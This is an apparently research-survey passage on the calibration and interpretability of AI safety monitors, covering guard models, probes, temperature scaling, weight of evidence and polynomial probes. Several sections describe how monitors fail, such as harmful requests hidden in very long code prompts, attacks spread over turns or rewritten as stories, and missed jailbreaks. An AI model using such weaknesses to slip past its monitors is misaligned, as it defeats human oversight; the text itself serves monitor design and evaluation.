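*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017) drew wide attention to overconfidence in deep networks. One cause is the cross-entropy loss. A large network can often classify every training example correctly, and so can a linear probe with thousands of inputs and a small training set. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 then lowers the training loss further without changing any classification. For a harmful example, the loss is 0.13 at a logit of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits away from zero unless the developer penalises large weights or stops early.

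Some verdicts on new messages are wrong, and larger logits increase the loss on those verdicts. If 90% of the verdicts on a group of new messages are correct, a logit of ln 9, or about 2.2, gives the lowest average loss for that group, 0.33. A logit of 8 corresponds to a confidence of 0.9997 and gives an average loss of 0.80, nearly all of it from the 10% of verdicts that are wrong.

Temperature scaling, from the same 2017 paper, shrinks the logits after training. It divides each one by a single positive number $T$, so a two-class output becomes $\sigma(z/T)$. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples not used in training. For messages with logits of 8, 4 and −2, setting $T = 4$ changes the outputs from 0.9997, 0.98 and 0.12 to 0.88, 0.73 and 0.38. Scaling preserves the order of the outputs and which side of 0.5 each one falls on, so it cannot change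 AUPRC or accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

Temperature scaling applies the same $T$ to every message, so it can correct average confidence but not errors in confidence that depend on the message. If homework questions and disguised attacks both get a logit of 4, they get the same probability at every value of $T$, even if the verdict is nearly always right for the homework questions and often wrong for the attacks.

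### Guard models

A guard model generates text, so computing a probability from it requires an extra step. The researcher takes the logits of the two answer tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and applies a softmax to those two alone.

Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on answers (MD-Judge). ECE varied widely between datasets. The first version of Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection for testing attacks. On one set of test prompts, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, and the team concludes that guard models tend to be overconfident.

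One of its results doesn't quite fit that conclusion. On jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with an ECE of 34.9%. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures describe the same prompts, most of the calibration error must come from correct verdicts with low confidence. Temperature scaling with $T$ above 1 would make this worse by lowering their confidence further.

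Temperature scaling helped only modestly, and a temperature fitted on one kind of message can fail on another. The team fitted $T$ on XSTest, a small set of prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming wording, and used that value everywhere. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but only from 29.8% to 29.1% on average over the other six prompt datasets. Results on answers were better. Average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, but rose for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated.

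The same study tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. This method runs the guard on a blank message and divides the odds for every real message by the odds for the blank one. With two classes, this subtracts a constant from each logit, as the base-rate correction does. It lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On answers, it nearly tripled MD-Judge's average ECE.

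One cause of unreliable probabilities is that a single word can produce a fairly confident verdict of harm, even when the prompt contains no request. When the whole prompt was the word "unsafe", Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 18.2%, compared with 75.5% when the prompt was a single space. Liu and colleagues describe this as a weakness of many guards, but only three of the six they tested gave "safe" a probability below 50%, and one of those had also done so for the single space. WildGuard still gave "safe" a probability of 92.0%.

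In another test, they asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge a blank answer. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the prompt was harmless and 16.4% when it was harmful, although the answer was blank both times. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with real text. When they paired 250 safe answers with an unsafe prompt instead of a safe one, the share that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers. A score presented as the probability that an answer is harmful may therefore depend largely on the prompt.

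### Strong ranking with poor calibration

Lek and colleagues attribute such failures to training on a single verdict token. The model can get that token right using any feature that separates the two classes in the training data, and the loss does not require it to account for the rest of the message. When they showed prompts to guard models a tenth at a time, the predicted probability of harm often jumped to nearly 1 at one phrase, such as "credit card details".

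Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, turns the task round. It hides 15% of the tokens in a message and measures how well a language model can fill them in, once under the label "safe" and once under the label "unsafe". The difference between the two log-likelihoods serves as the logit. By Bayes' rule, it would be the exact log-odds of harm if the likelihoods were correct and the classes equally common. The team compared it with 12 other guards, four of which appear here:

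| Guard | AUPRC (%) | ECE (%) | Average cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.06 | 13.84 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.73 | 10.91 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.66 | 8.75 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.34 | 9.51 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.05 | 12.74 | 1.69 |

AUPRC is averaged over six datasets, and the other two columns also include a seventh that contains only harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard ranked messages best of the 13 guards but was worse calibrated than Llama Guard 3, which ranked them much less well. Llama Guard 4 had a moderate ECE but a cross-entropy loss of 1.69, more than twice the 0.69 that a constant output of 0.5 would give. The likely reason is a minority of near-certain wrong verdicts, because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than ECE does.

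LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, but 8.75% is still a large error for a score used as a probability. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new scoring method. Reading a direct verdict from the same weights lowered both AUPRC and F1, but the paper reports no calibration figures for that version. The base model or the training data could account for part of the difference.

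A guard that produces only a label can be well calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, which takes a prompt, an answer and sometimes an image, and outputs one probability without generating text. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, or 1.5% after fitting a single temperature. The paper compares it with GuardReasoner-VL, which writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, and finds that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were at zero or one.

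A plausible explanation is that the verdict token comes after the reasoning. Once the model has written that an answer is harmful, the verdict "harmful" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. The score is therefore conditional on one particular piece of reasoning as well as on the message. Averaging the score over several pieces of reasoning would still give a value close to zero or one for nearly all messages, since Na found that two independent runs disagreed on only 2.5% of text cases. Na tested only one reasoning guard, with a different base model from ResponseGuard, so the result may not hold for reasoning guards in general.

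### The risk of an unfinished answer

A monitor that can stop an answer halfway needs a different probability. After a few tokens, an answer may consist of "Sure, here is an overview of how", which is harmless so far but could still become unsafe. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) defines the target as the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe, given the prompt and the language model's state after $k$ tokens.

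ProbGuard's training targets are estimates from sampling. From each unfinished answer, the language model writes 16 separate continuations of up to 512 tokens, and a judge model labels each result. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.25. ProbGuard trains on these fractions with cross-entropy, which is lowest when the output equals the average target for that input, for the same reason as with labels of 0 and 1. Its input includes the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so it has some information about words the language model could have chosen but didn't.

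For answers by Qwen3-8B to prompts from one safety dataset, ProbGuard's ECE after ten tokens was 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best of 13 other methods. ECE here compares predicted risk with the sampled fraction. Existing guards were at a disadvantage because nobody had trained them to predict that fraction. A version of ProbGuard that received only the chosen tokens did about as well on the same data, with an ECE of 1.8% and a slightly higher squared error. ProbGuard's advantage over the older guards therefore seems to come mostly from being trained to predict the sampled fraction, and little from the extra probabilities it receives. Huang and colleagues claim the best calibration in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in one of them another method, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower ECE (9.4% against 9.9%).

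The sampled targets also have errors. With 16 continuations and a true risk of 0.5, the standard error is 0.125. The judge adds a systematic error, since on a test set it labelled 5.8% of safe answers and 94.4% of unsafe answers as unsafe. If those rates held for every opening, a true risk of $r$ would give an average target of $0.058 + 0.886r$, so an answer with no risk would get 0.058. The reported ECE does not measure this bias, because the team tested ProbGuard against fractions produced by the same judge.

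### From short prompts to very long ones

A calibrated monitor can become miscalibrated when the traffic changes. Llama Guard's expected calibration error on answers to jailbreaks was 10.5% when Llama 2 wrote the answers and 49.4% when Solar, another open model, wrote them. An operator who replaces the chatbot may need to check the monitor's calibration again.

Kramár and colleagues studied several such changes for their Gemini probes, which look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, mostly short prompts. In use, people also paste whole code repositories into Gemini. To imitate this, the team inserted harmful requests into long stretches of open-source code, and built harmless long prompts in the same way, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. They set the probes' thresholds using validation data that contained no long prompts.

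| Monitor | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) | Weighted error, all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
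| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.06 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The averaging probe failed because a 20-token request carries only about 0.002% of the weight in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, which helps with short prompts, but in long ones hundreds of thousands of small weights can still add up to more than a few large ones.

Taking a maximum avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts. Suppose each token has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The moving-average probe, which had done well in Anthropic's tests, takes a maximum. It caught nearly all the long attacks here, but flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations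 about security.

The design the team selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and outputs the highest average. A short request can dominate its own window, while a single odd token has less influence than it would under a plain maximum. The team trained this design only on short prompts, and it did almost as well as an attention probe that was also trained on long prompts and cost 22 times as much to train.

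Other changes remained difficult for the selected probe, which missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the text and instructions, missed 14% and 21%, respectively. A better way of combining token scores helps the probe find an attack surrounded by other text, but it doesn't help when the attack itself looks different.

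These are error rates at one threshold per monitor, not calibration errors, but they show that the meaning of a score can change with prompt length. For the averaging probe, a score just below the threshold was good evidence that a short prompt was harmless but gave almost no information about a long one.

### Whether a ranking and a threshold are enough

Unreliable probabilities may matter little to an operator if the monitor scores dangerous messages above harmless ones, because the operator can then set the threshold wherever the rate of alarms is tolerable. Temperature scaling, for example, can greatly change calibration without changing which messages the monitor can catch at a given false-alarm rate. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, Qwen3Guard had a higher AUPRC than LLaDA-Guard (89.8% against 84.5%) but a lower F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (68.9% against 77.6%). A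 better threshold might well have closed the gap in F1.

The reply covers a single monitor with a single threshold. It doesn't cover a threshold calculated from how bad misses and false alarms are, because that calculation requires the score to be a posterior probability. It also doesn't cover a weighted sum of two monitors' logits. If one monitor's logits are usually near ±20 and the other's near ±2, the first determines the result in almost every case, regardless of how strong the evidence from each one is.

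Even a single threshold can fail when the false-alarm rate must be very low. Suppose 300 out of 10,000 harmless messages have a score of exactly 1, and the operator can tolerate 10 false alarms. No threshold can separate 10 of those messages from the rest, so the operator has to accept all 300 false alarms or flag nothing. Na found that GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall when limited to a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is still far too high for most services. He gives no matching figure for ResponseGuard, so the comparison is incomplete.

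Rounding may cause part of such a loss. In 32-bit floating point, the sigmoid of any logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so storing logits instead of probabilities preserves the order of messages above that point. If the logits themselves rank harmless messages among the harmful ones, neither storing them nor rescaling them with a temperature will help.

Test sets are also too small to measure very low false positive rates reliably. The Gemini study's test set had 812 harmless long prompts, and the selected probe's false positive rate of 1.23% corresponds to 10 of them. A target of 0.1% would correspond to less than one prompt. The plain attention probe flagged none, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.4%. AUPRC is little help here because it averages over all thresholds, while a monitor operates at the extreme end of the ranking.

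Finally, the threshold has to remain suitable as traffic changes. An operator can keep false alarms under control without labels, because nearly all traffic is harmless, so the overall alarm rate closely approximates the false-alarm rate. If alarms on long prompts jump from 0.1% to 13%, the operator can raise the threshold for those prompts. The operator can't detect missed attacks from the alarm rate, however. The plain attention probe's alarm rate would have looked excellent even though the probe missed 88% of long attacks. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught many of them, but only if they still scored higher than harmless prompts of the same length, and checking this requires labelled long attacks.

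## Splitting the log-odds into separate pieces of evidence

An operator who sees a score of 0.80 knows that the message is probably harmful, but not which parts of it produced the score. Splitting up the probability works badly, because the same piece of evidence may raise it from 1% to 17% in one message and from 17% to 80% in another. On the log-odds scale both increases are about 3.0, so a reader can list the contributions of each piece of evidence and add them up.

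### Weight of evidence

In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), the statistician I. J. Good defines the weight of evidence that an observation $E$ provides for a hypothesis $H$ as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

$$W(H:E) = \ln\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times this ratio, taking logarithms gives a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \ln\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} + W(H:E).$$

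Good argues that, apart from the choice of unit, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only definition of weight that meets three requirements. First, the weight should depend only on how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Second, the final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. Third, the weights of successive observations should add up.

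Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, and any other number is 0.8 times as likely. Alan Turing, who used weight of evidence in wartime codebreaking, measured it in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of these ratios. A six is worth about +3 decibans and any other number about −1, so four sixes in ten throws add up to about +6, which multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by about four. Good thought that one deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence a person could notice.

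For two observations, Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, gives the general rule

$$W(H:E_1\,\&\,E_2) = W(H:E_1) + W(H:E_2\mid E_1).$$

The last term is the weight of the second observation once the first is known. If the two observations are independent both when $H$ is true and when it is false, this term equals $W(H:E_2)$. If the second observation only repeats the first, the term is zero.

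Suppose that 1% of messages are harmful and that a monitor checks for two signs, each 20 times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones. The prior log-odds are $\ln(1/99) = -4.60$, and each sign has a weight of $\ln 20 = 3.00$.

| What the monitor has found | Sum | Log-odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing examined yet | −4.60 | −4.60 | 0.01 |
| One sign | −4.60 + 3.00 | −1.60 | 0.17 |
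| Two signs, independent within each class | −4.60 + 3.00 + 3.00 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Two signs, the second a repeat of the first | −4.60 + 3.00 + 0 | −1.60 | 0.17 |

Counting messages gives the same answers. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and each sign occurs in 60% of harmful messages and 3% of harmless ones. If the signs are independent within each class, both occur in 360 harmful messages and about 89 harmless ones, so the probability that a message with both signs is harmful is 360/449, or about 0.80. If the signs always occur together, they occur in 600 harmful messages and 2,970 harmless ones, and the probability is 600/3,570, or about 0.17.

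The two signs have to be independent within each class, but not across all traffic. In the independent case, they still occur together across all traffic about three and a half times as often as they would by chance, because harmful messages tend to have both. An operator who checks for correlation without separating the classes would therefore find it even when adding the weights is correct.

Even when the weights of evidence are added correctly, the total can favour the wrong hypothesis. Turing showed that if the total follows a bell curve, its variance in natural-log units is twice its average. If the total favours the true hypothesis by 3.0 on average, its standard deviation is about 2.4, and it favours the false hypothesis in roughly 11% of cases.

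### From naive Bayes to a linear probe

Naive Bayes is a classifier that treats all its inputs as independent within each class and adds up their weights. Its developer only has to measure how often each sign occurs in each class. A missing sign is evidence too. With the frequencies above, a sign that is present has a weight of 3.00, and one that is absent has a weight of $\ln(0.40/0.97) = -0.89$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when a sign is present and 0 when it is absent, the logit is

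$$z = -6.37 + 3.88\,x_1 + 3.88\,x_2.$$

The coefficient 3.88 is the difference between a sign's weight when present and its weight when absent. The constant is the prior log-odds minus 0.89 for each sign.

Logistic regression, linear probes and the last layer of any classifier with a sigmoid output all have the same form. In the toy monitor, the two hidden units contributed 3 and 0 to the logit and the constant contributed −1. The score head of a reward model also computes a weighted sum, but that sum is not the log-odds of a class.

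The two methods differ in how they set the coefficients. Logistic regression fits all of them together by minimising cross-entropy and assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed within a class. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison state that the two methods converge to the same classifier as the amount of data grows without limit, if the inputs are independent within each class. With limited data, neither is always better. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) found that logistic regression has the lower error with enough data, but that naive Bayes may approach its higher final error with much less data.

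Reading each product $w_i x_i$ in a linear probe as the weight of evidence from input $i$ requires some care, even when the inputs are independent within each class. The weight of evidence from each input must be a straight-line function of that input. This is always true of a yes-or-no input. It is true of a continuous input, such as an activation, if the values are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both classes. Batra's lecture slides on logistic regression cover this case. For example, if an activation averages 1 in harmless messages and 2 in harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, its weight of evidence is $x - 1.5$. If the standard deviations differ, the formula also contains an $x^2$ term, which a linear probe doesn't have.

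The example also shows why the product $w x$ can mislead. At $x = 3$ the weight of evidence is 1.5, but the product is 3, because the offset of −1.5 is part of the probe's constant. A probe has only one constant, which combines the base rate in the training data with an offset from every input, and the probe's weights alone aren't enough to separate them. Comparing two messages avoids the problem because the offsets cancel.

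Finally, the fitted numbers have to match real frequencies. A fitted model may differ from the true distribution of the data, so the log-ratio of its likelihoods is a weight of evidence only if it is calibrated, as *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out. A total of 3.0, for instance, should occur about 20 times as often among harmful messages as among harmless ones.

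### What correlated inputs do to the weights

Suppose again that the second sign always accompanies the first. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice and outputs 0.80 when the correct posterior is 0.17. Logistic regression avoids this mistake because it fits the coefficients together, but they are no longer unique. Any two that add up to 3.88, such as 3.88 and 0 or 10 and −6.12, give the same output for every message. The usual penalty on large weights favours an even split of 1.94 each, which makes each sign look half as informative as it is.

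Correlation can also give a large weight to an input that is uninformative on its own. Suppose one activation rises with both the danger and the length of a message, and another rises only with length. If length is unrelated to harm, the second activation alone is not evidence of harm or safety. But a probe can subtract it from the first to isolate the danger, so the second activation gets a negative weight, which someone reading the weights might mistake for evidence of safety. With thousands of correlated activations, a probe can contain many such corrections, and its output may still be excellent.

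An exact decomposition exists even for correlated inputs. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use Good's general rule and give each input its weight conditional on the inputs before it:

$$W(H:x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P(x_i\mid x_{i-1},\dots,x_1,H)}{P(x_i\mid x_{i-1},\dots,x_1,\text{not }H)}.$$

The parts always add up to the correct total, but the size of each part depends on the order in which the signs are counted. If two signs always occur together, whichever is counted first gets 3.00 and the other gets 0. Computing the parts also requires likelihoods, which a probe does not supply, so someone has to estimate them separately.

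Alvarez-Melis and colleagues combine the features of long inputs into groups, such as related symptoms in a medical record, and report one weight per group. They show the prior log-odds separately because people tend to neglect base rates. Most of the ten machine-learning practitioners they interviewed used the tool successfully, although some struggled with the idea of a prior class probability.

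### Signs that matter only together

A weighted sum gives each sign the same effect whatever else the message contains, which is wrong if a message is dangerous only when two signs occur together. The table describes a training set with equal numbers of four kinds of message. Its last column shows the probabilities given by the weighted sum with the lowest cross-entropy.

| Names a toxic chemical | Asks how to make something | Share harmful | Best weighted sum |
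|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% | 1% |
| yes | no | 10% | 19% |
| no | yes | 10% | 19% |
| yes | yes | 90% | 81% |

More training cannot close the gap, because in any weighted sum the log-odds of the top and bottom rows must add up to the same total as those of the two middle rows. The true totals are 0 and −4.39.

At a threshold of 50%, the weighted sum gives the right verdict in every row. At a threshold of 15%, which an operator might choose to miss fewer harmful messages, it flags every message that names a chemical but lacks the other sign, although these messages are no riskier than those with neither sign. The explanation is wrong at any threshold, because the sum adds 2.93 for each sign even when the other is absent, and neither sign has any effect alone. If messages were harmful only when exactly one sign was present, no weighted sum could get all four verdicts right.

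An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination of inputs. Here it needs only one product term, since $z = -2.20 + 4.39\,x_1x_2$ reproduces all four rows exactly.

Generalised additive models replace each straight line in the weighted sum with a curve, so that $z = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, and a reader can plot every curve. Such a model can include the $x^2$ that a linear probe lacks, or give a tenth chemical less weight than the first. But each curve still depends on only one input, so the model does no better than the weighted sum on the four-row table. Some versions add functions of selected pairs of inputs.

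A network with a hidden layer can represent interactions without anyone choosing the pairs in advance, but it has no list of terms to read. Methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how important each input was, but they sample at random, so two runs can disagree. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly repeated runs support the claim that a given set of inputs is the relevant one. They prove that if the claim comes from the method's own average, the weight of evidence for it grows without limit as the runs become more alike. This would happen even if the method picked the same wrong inputs every time, so detecting the error requires a comparison with inputs that are relevant on independent grounds.

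### Truncated Polynomial Classifiers

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with products of activations, so that each interaction has a term of its own. Their input is the average of each activation over all the tokens of a prompt. If $a_i$ is the average for activation $i$, the logit is

$$z = w_0 + \sum_i w_i a_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_i a_j + \sum_{i,j,k} w_{ijk}\,a_i a_j a_k + \dots$$

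The order of a term is the number of activations multiplied together in it. The constant and the first-order terms together form an ordinary linear probe, the second-order terms cover pairs of activations, and the third-order terms cover triplets. Most experiments use terms up to the fifth order. A truncated polynomial keeps only the terms up to some lower order.

Separate weights for every product would take up far too much memory, so the classifier computes the terms of order $k$ as

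$$\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_r\,(u_r\cdot a)^k,$$

where each $u_r\cdot a$ is a weighted sum of all the activations. Expanding the power recovers the individual weights. With two activations, for example, $0.5\,(a_1-a_2)^2 = 0.5\,a_1^2 - a_1a_2 + 0.5\,a_2^2$, so the pair has a weight of −1. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 5,376 activations per layer, each order above the first adds 344,128 parameters.

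Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial one order at a time. They fit the linear probe by logistic regression and freeze its weights. They then add the second-order terms and train only those terms, using cross-entropy on the combined logit, and freeze them before moving on to the third order. Every truncation is therefore a working classifier. When the team trained only the full polynomial, the truncated versions were unreliable.

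Freezing has a drawback for readers, because the linear weights keep the values that worked best without any interactions. On the four-row table, each sign would keep its weight of 2.93. The second-order terms can correct the bottom three rows by adding −0.73 for each sign and 2.20 for the pair, but they can't correct the top row, where both inputs and all their products are zero. This exact failure depends on coding "no" as zero, but an activation's first-order contribution generally differs from its effect in the full polynomial.

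An operator can use the same polynomial order for every prompt or let the classifier stop early. To stop early, the classifier adds higher-order terms only while the probability remains in an uncertain middle range, such as 10% to 90%. A prompt with a linear logit of −4 has a probability of about 2%, so evaluation stops at once. A prompt with a linear logit of 0.4 has a probability of 60%, so the classifier adds the second-order term. If that term raises the logit by 1.1, the probability is 82% and evaluation continues. If the third-order term raises it by another 1.0, the probability reaches 92% and evaluation stops. With a suitable range, early stopping often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

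### Results on WildGuardMix

The main test used WildGuardMix, which has about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Many of the prompts are deliberately deceptive. Oldfield and colleagues compared the polynomial with a linear probe, a bilinear probe that uses only products of pairs, and a multilayer probe with a ReLU hidden layer and about as many parameters as the polynomial. The table shows F1 scores on the test prompts as percentages, averaged over five training runs.

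| Monitored model | Linear | Bilinear | Multilayer | Polynomial, fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the multilayer probe on all four models, but by at most 0.71 points. With 1,700 prompts, most of these margins are differences of only a few verdicts. More usefully, the polynomial writes out the interactions without losing accuracy compared with a hidden layer of the same size.

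The polynomial's gain over the linear probe ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 points. For Qwen3, the polynomial led by 1.85 points on prompts held out from the training collection, but this lead almost disappeared on the separate test set. Interactions that help on one collection of prompts may not help on another. These figures are averages, and the gain was larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, the full polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes.

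The advantage was larger on ToxicChat, which none of the probes had trained on. F1 rose from 46.3% for the linear probe to 57.7% for the polynomial. The false-alarm rate fell from 12.5% to 8.0% while recall rose from 78.7% to 82.2%, so moving the threshold alone cannot explain the improvement. Precision was still only 44.4%, which Oldfield and colleagues attribute mainly to different ideas of what counts as harmful.

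### Reading off the contributions

In a linear probe, activation $i$ contributes $w_i a_i$ to the logit. In the polynomial, a pair of different activations contributes

$$c_{ij} = (w_{ij}+w_{ji})\,a_i a_j.$$

This split is exact, whereas the importance scores for a multilayer probe are usually estimates. Oldfield and colleagues demonstrate the split on a request for nuclear bomb instructions, using Gemma and the terms up to the second order. The logit was 18.11. The pairs of activations that raised it most included 4830 with 2483 and 4830 with 4916, which each added 0.005. The pair 4830 and 1960 lowered it by 0.002.

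These contributions are faithful to the classifier but tiny. It would take 200 pairs, each contributing as much as the largest one, to move the logit by 1. The paper acknowledges that the combinations are dense and not obviously legible to humans.

The contributions explain how the classifier reached its logit, but they are not weights of evidence in Good's sense, because the logit can be much larger than the evidence supports. Read as log-odds, 18.11 means odds of about 73 million to one, far more than a training set of some 69,000 prompts could justify. Oldfield and colleagues found the polynomial reasonably well calibrated overall, but its extreme logits could still be exaggerated, because probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999999 are almost the same.

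### How the number of terms grows

With $D$ inputs, there are $\binom{D+k-1}{k}$ different products of order $k$, including products such as $a_1^2$ and counting $a_1a_2$ and $a_2a_1$ as one product. The table compares Gemma's 5,376 activations with a hypothetical monitor that has 20 named inputs.

| Order | New terms with 20 inputs | New terms with 5,376 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5,376 |
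| 2 | 210 | 14.5 million |
| 3 | 1,540 | 25.9 billion |
| 4 | 8,855 | 35 trillion |
| 5 | 42,504 | 37 quadrillion |

Reading Gemma's second-order terms at one per second, without stopping, would take more than five months. The compact formula stores fewer weights, but expanding its powers still gives nearly every product its own weight. Leaving the powers unexpanded gives only 64 contributions per order, but a reader cannot interpret them because each comes from a weighted sum of all 5,376 activations.

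The highest-order terms may not be worth including. When Oldfield and colleagues continued training to the tenth order on Gemma, F1 levelled off. The bilinear probe, which stops at pairwise terms, came within 0.1 points of the fifth-order polynomial on Gemma and beat it on Llama. An auditor who stopped at pairs would often lose little accuracy, but would still have 14.5 million terms to examine.

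Oldfield and colleagues suggest allowing interactions only between a few important activations, or replacing the activations with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features. Either change would shorten the list for any one message. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the squared terms add nothing new, which leaves 190 pairs. A person could check those in a day or two if each input had a meaning that could be put into words.

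## Converting a network exactly into a decision tree

A decision tree can exactly describe a network whose hidden units are ReLUs. No single list of weights can describe a network with hidden units, because the weight of one input depends on the values of the others.

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests. An input starts at the top test, and each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the output. In most trees, each test checks one feature of the input, such as whether a message names a toxic chemical. Trees converted from networks have oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of several features.

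### A monitor with four leaves

Suppose a toy monitor receives two numbers between 0 and 1 for each message. The number $a$ rates how dangerous the subject is, and $b$ rates how much procedural detail the message asks for. The monitor has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad z = 6h_1 - 2h_2 - 2.$$

The unit $h_1$ outputs $a+b-1$ if $a+b$ is above 1, and 0 otherwise, so it is linear once we know the result of that test. Likewise, $h_2$ is linear once we know whether $b$ is above $a$. For each of the four possible pairs of results, substituting the corresponding linear expressions for $h_1$ and $h_2$ into the formula for $z$ gives one leaf of the tree.

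| Is $a+b>1$? | Is $b>a$? | Logit at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | $6(a+b-1)-2(b-a)-2 = 8a+4b-8$ |
| yes | no | $6(a+b-1)-2 = 6a+6b-8$ |
| no | yes | $-2(b-a)-2 = 2a-2b-2$ |
| no | no | $-2$ |

For a message with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, the network computes $h_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the logit is 3 − 2 = 1. In the tree, the answers are yes and no, and the leaf gives the same logit, 5.4 + 3.6 − 8 = 1. For a message with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$, the network computes 3 − 0.6 − 2 = 0.4. In the tree, both answers are yes, and the leaf gives 4.8 + 3.6 − 8 = 0.4. The probabilities for the two messages are about 0.73 and 0.60.

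An operator who flags messages above a probability of 0.5 needs to know only where the logit is positive. When $a+b$ is 1 or less, the logit is never above −2. The whole monitor therefore comes down to three lines:

> If a + b is at most 1, let the message through.
>
> Otherwise, if b is greater than a, flag the message when 2a + b is above 2.
>
> Otherwise, flag it when a + b is above 4/3.

These lines show that the monitor never flags a message whose subject rates 0.5 or lower, however much procedural detail it asks for, because $2a+b$ cannot exceed 2 when $a$ is 0.5 or less. This is hard to see in the network's formula, and an operator can now decide whether they want it. The tree also shows what would have changed a verdict. For example, the message with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$ would have passed if its procedural detail had rated 0.43 or lower.

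### The construction for any ReLU network

The same substitution works for any number of ReLU units in any number of layers. The tree tests the units in order, layer by layer, so when it reaches a unit, it has already determined whether each earlier unit is on or off. An earlier unit outputs 0 if it is off and a linear function of the original inputs if it is on. The next unit takes a weighted sum of these outputs, or of the inputs themselves if it is in the first layer, so the sum is also linear in the inputs. Testing whether the unit is on is therefore an oblique split, which checks whether a weighted sum of the original inputs is above some number. After the last hidden unit, the logit is also a linear function of the inputs, and it becomes the leaf.

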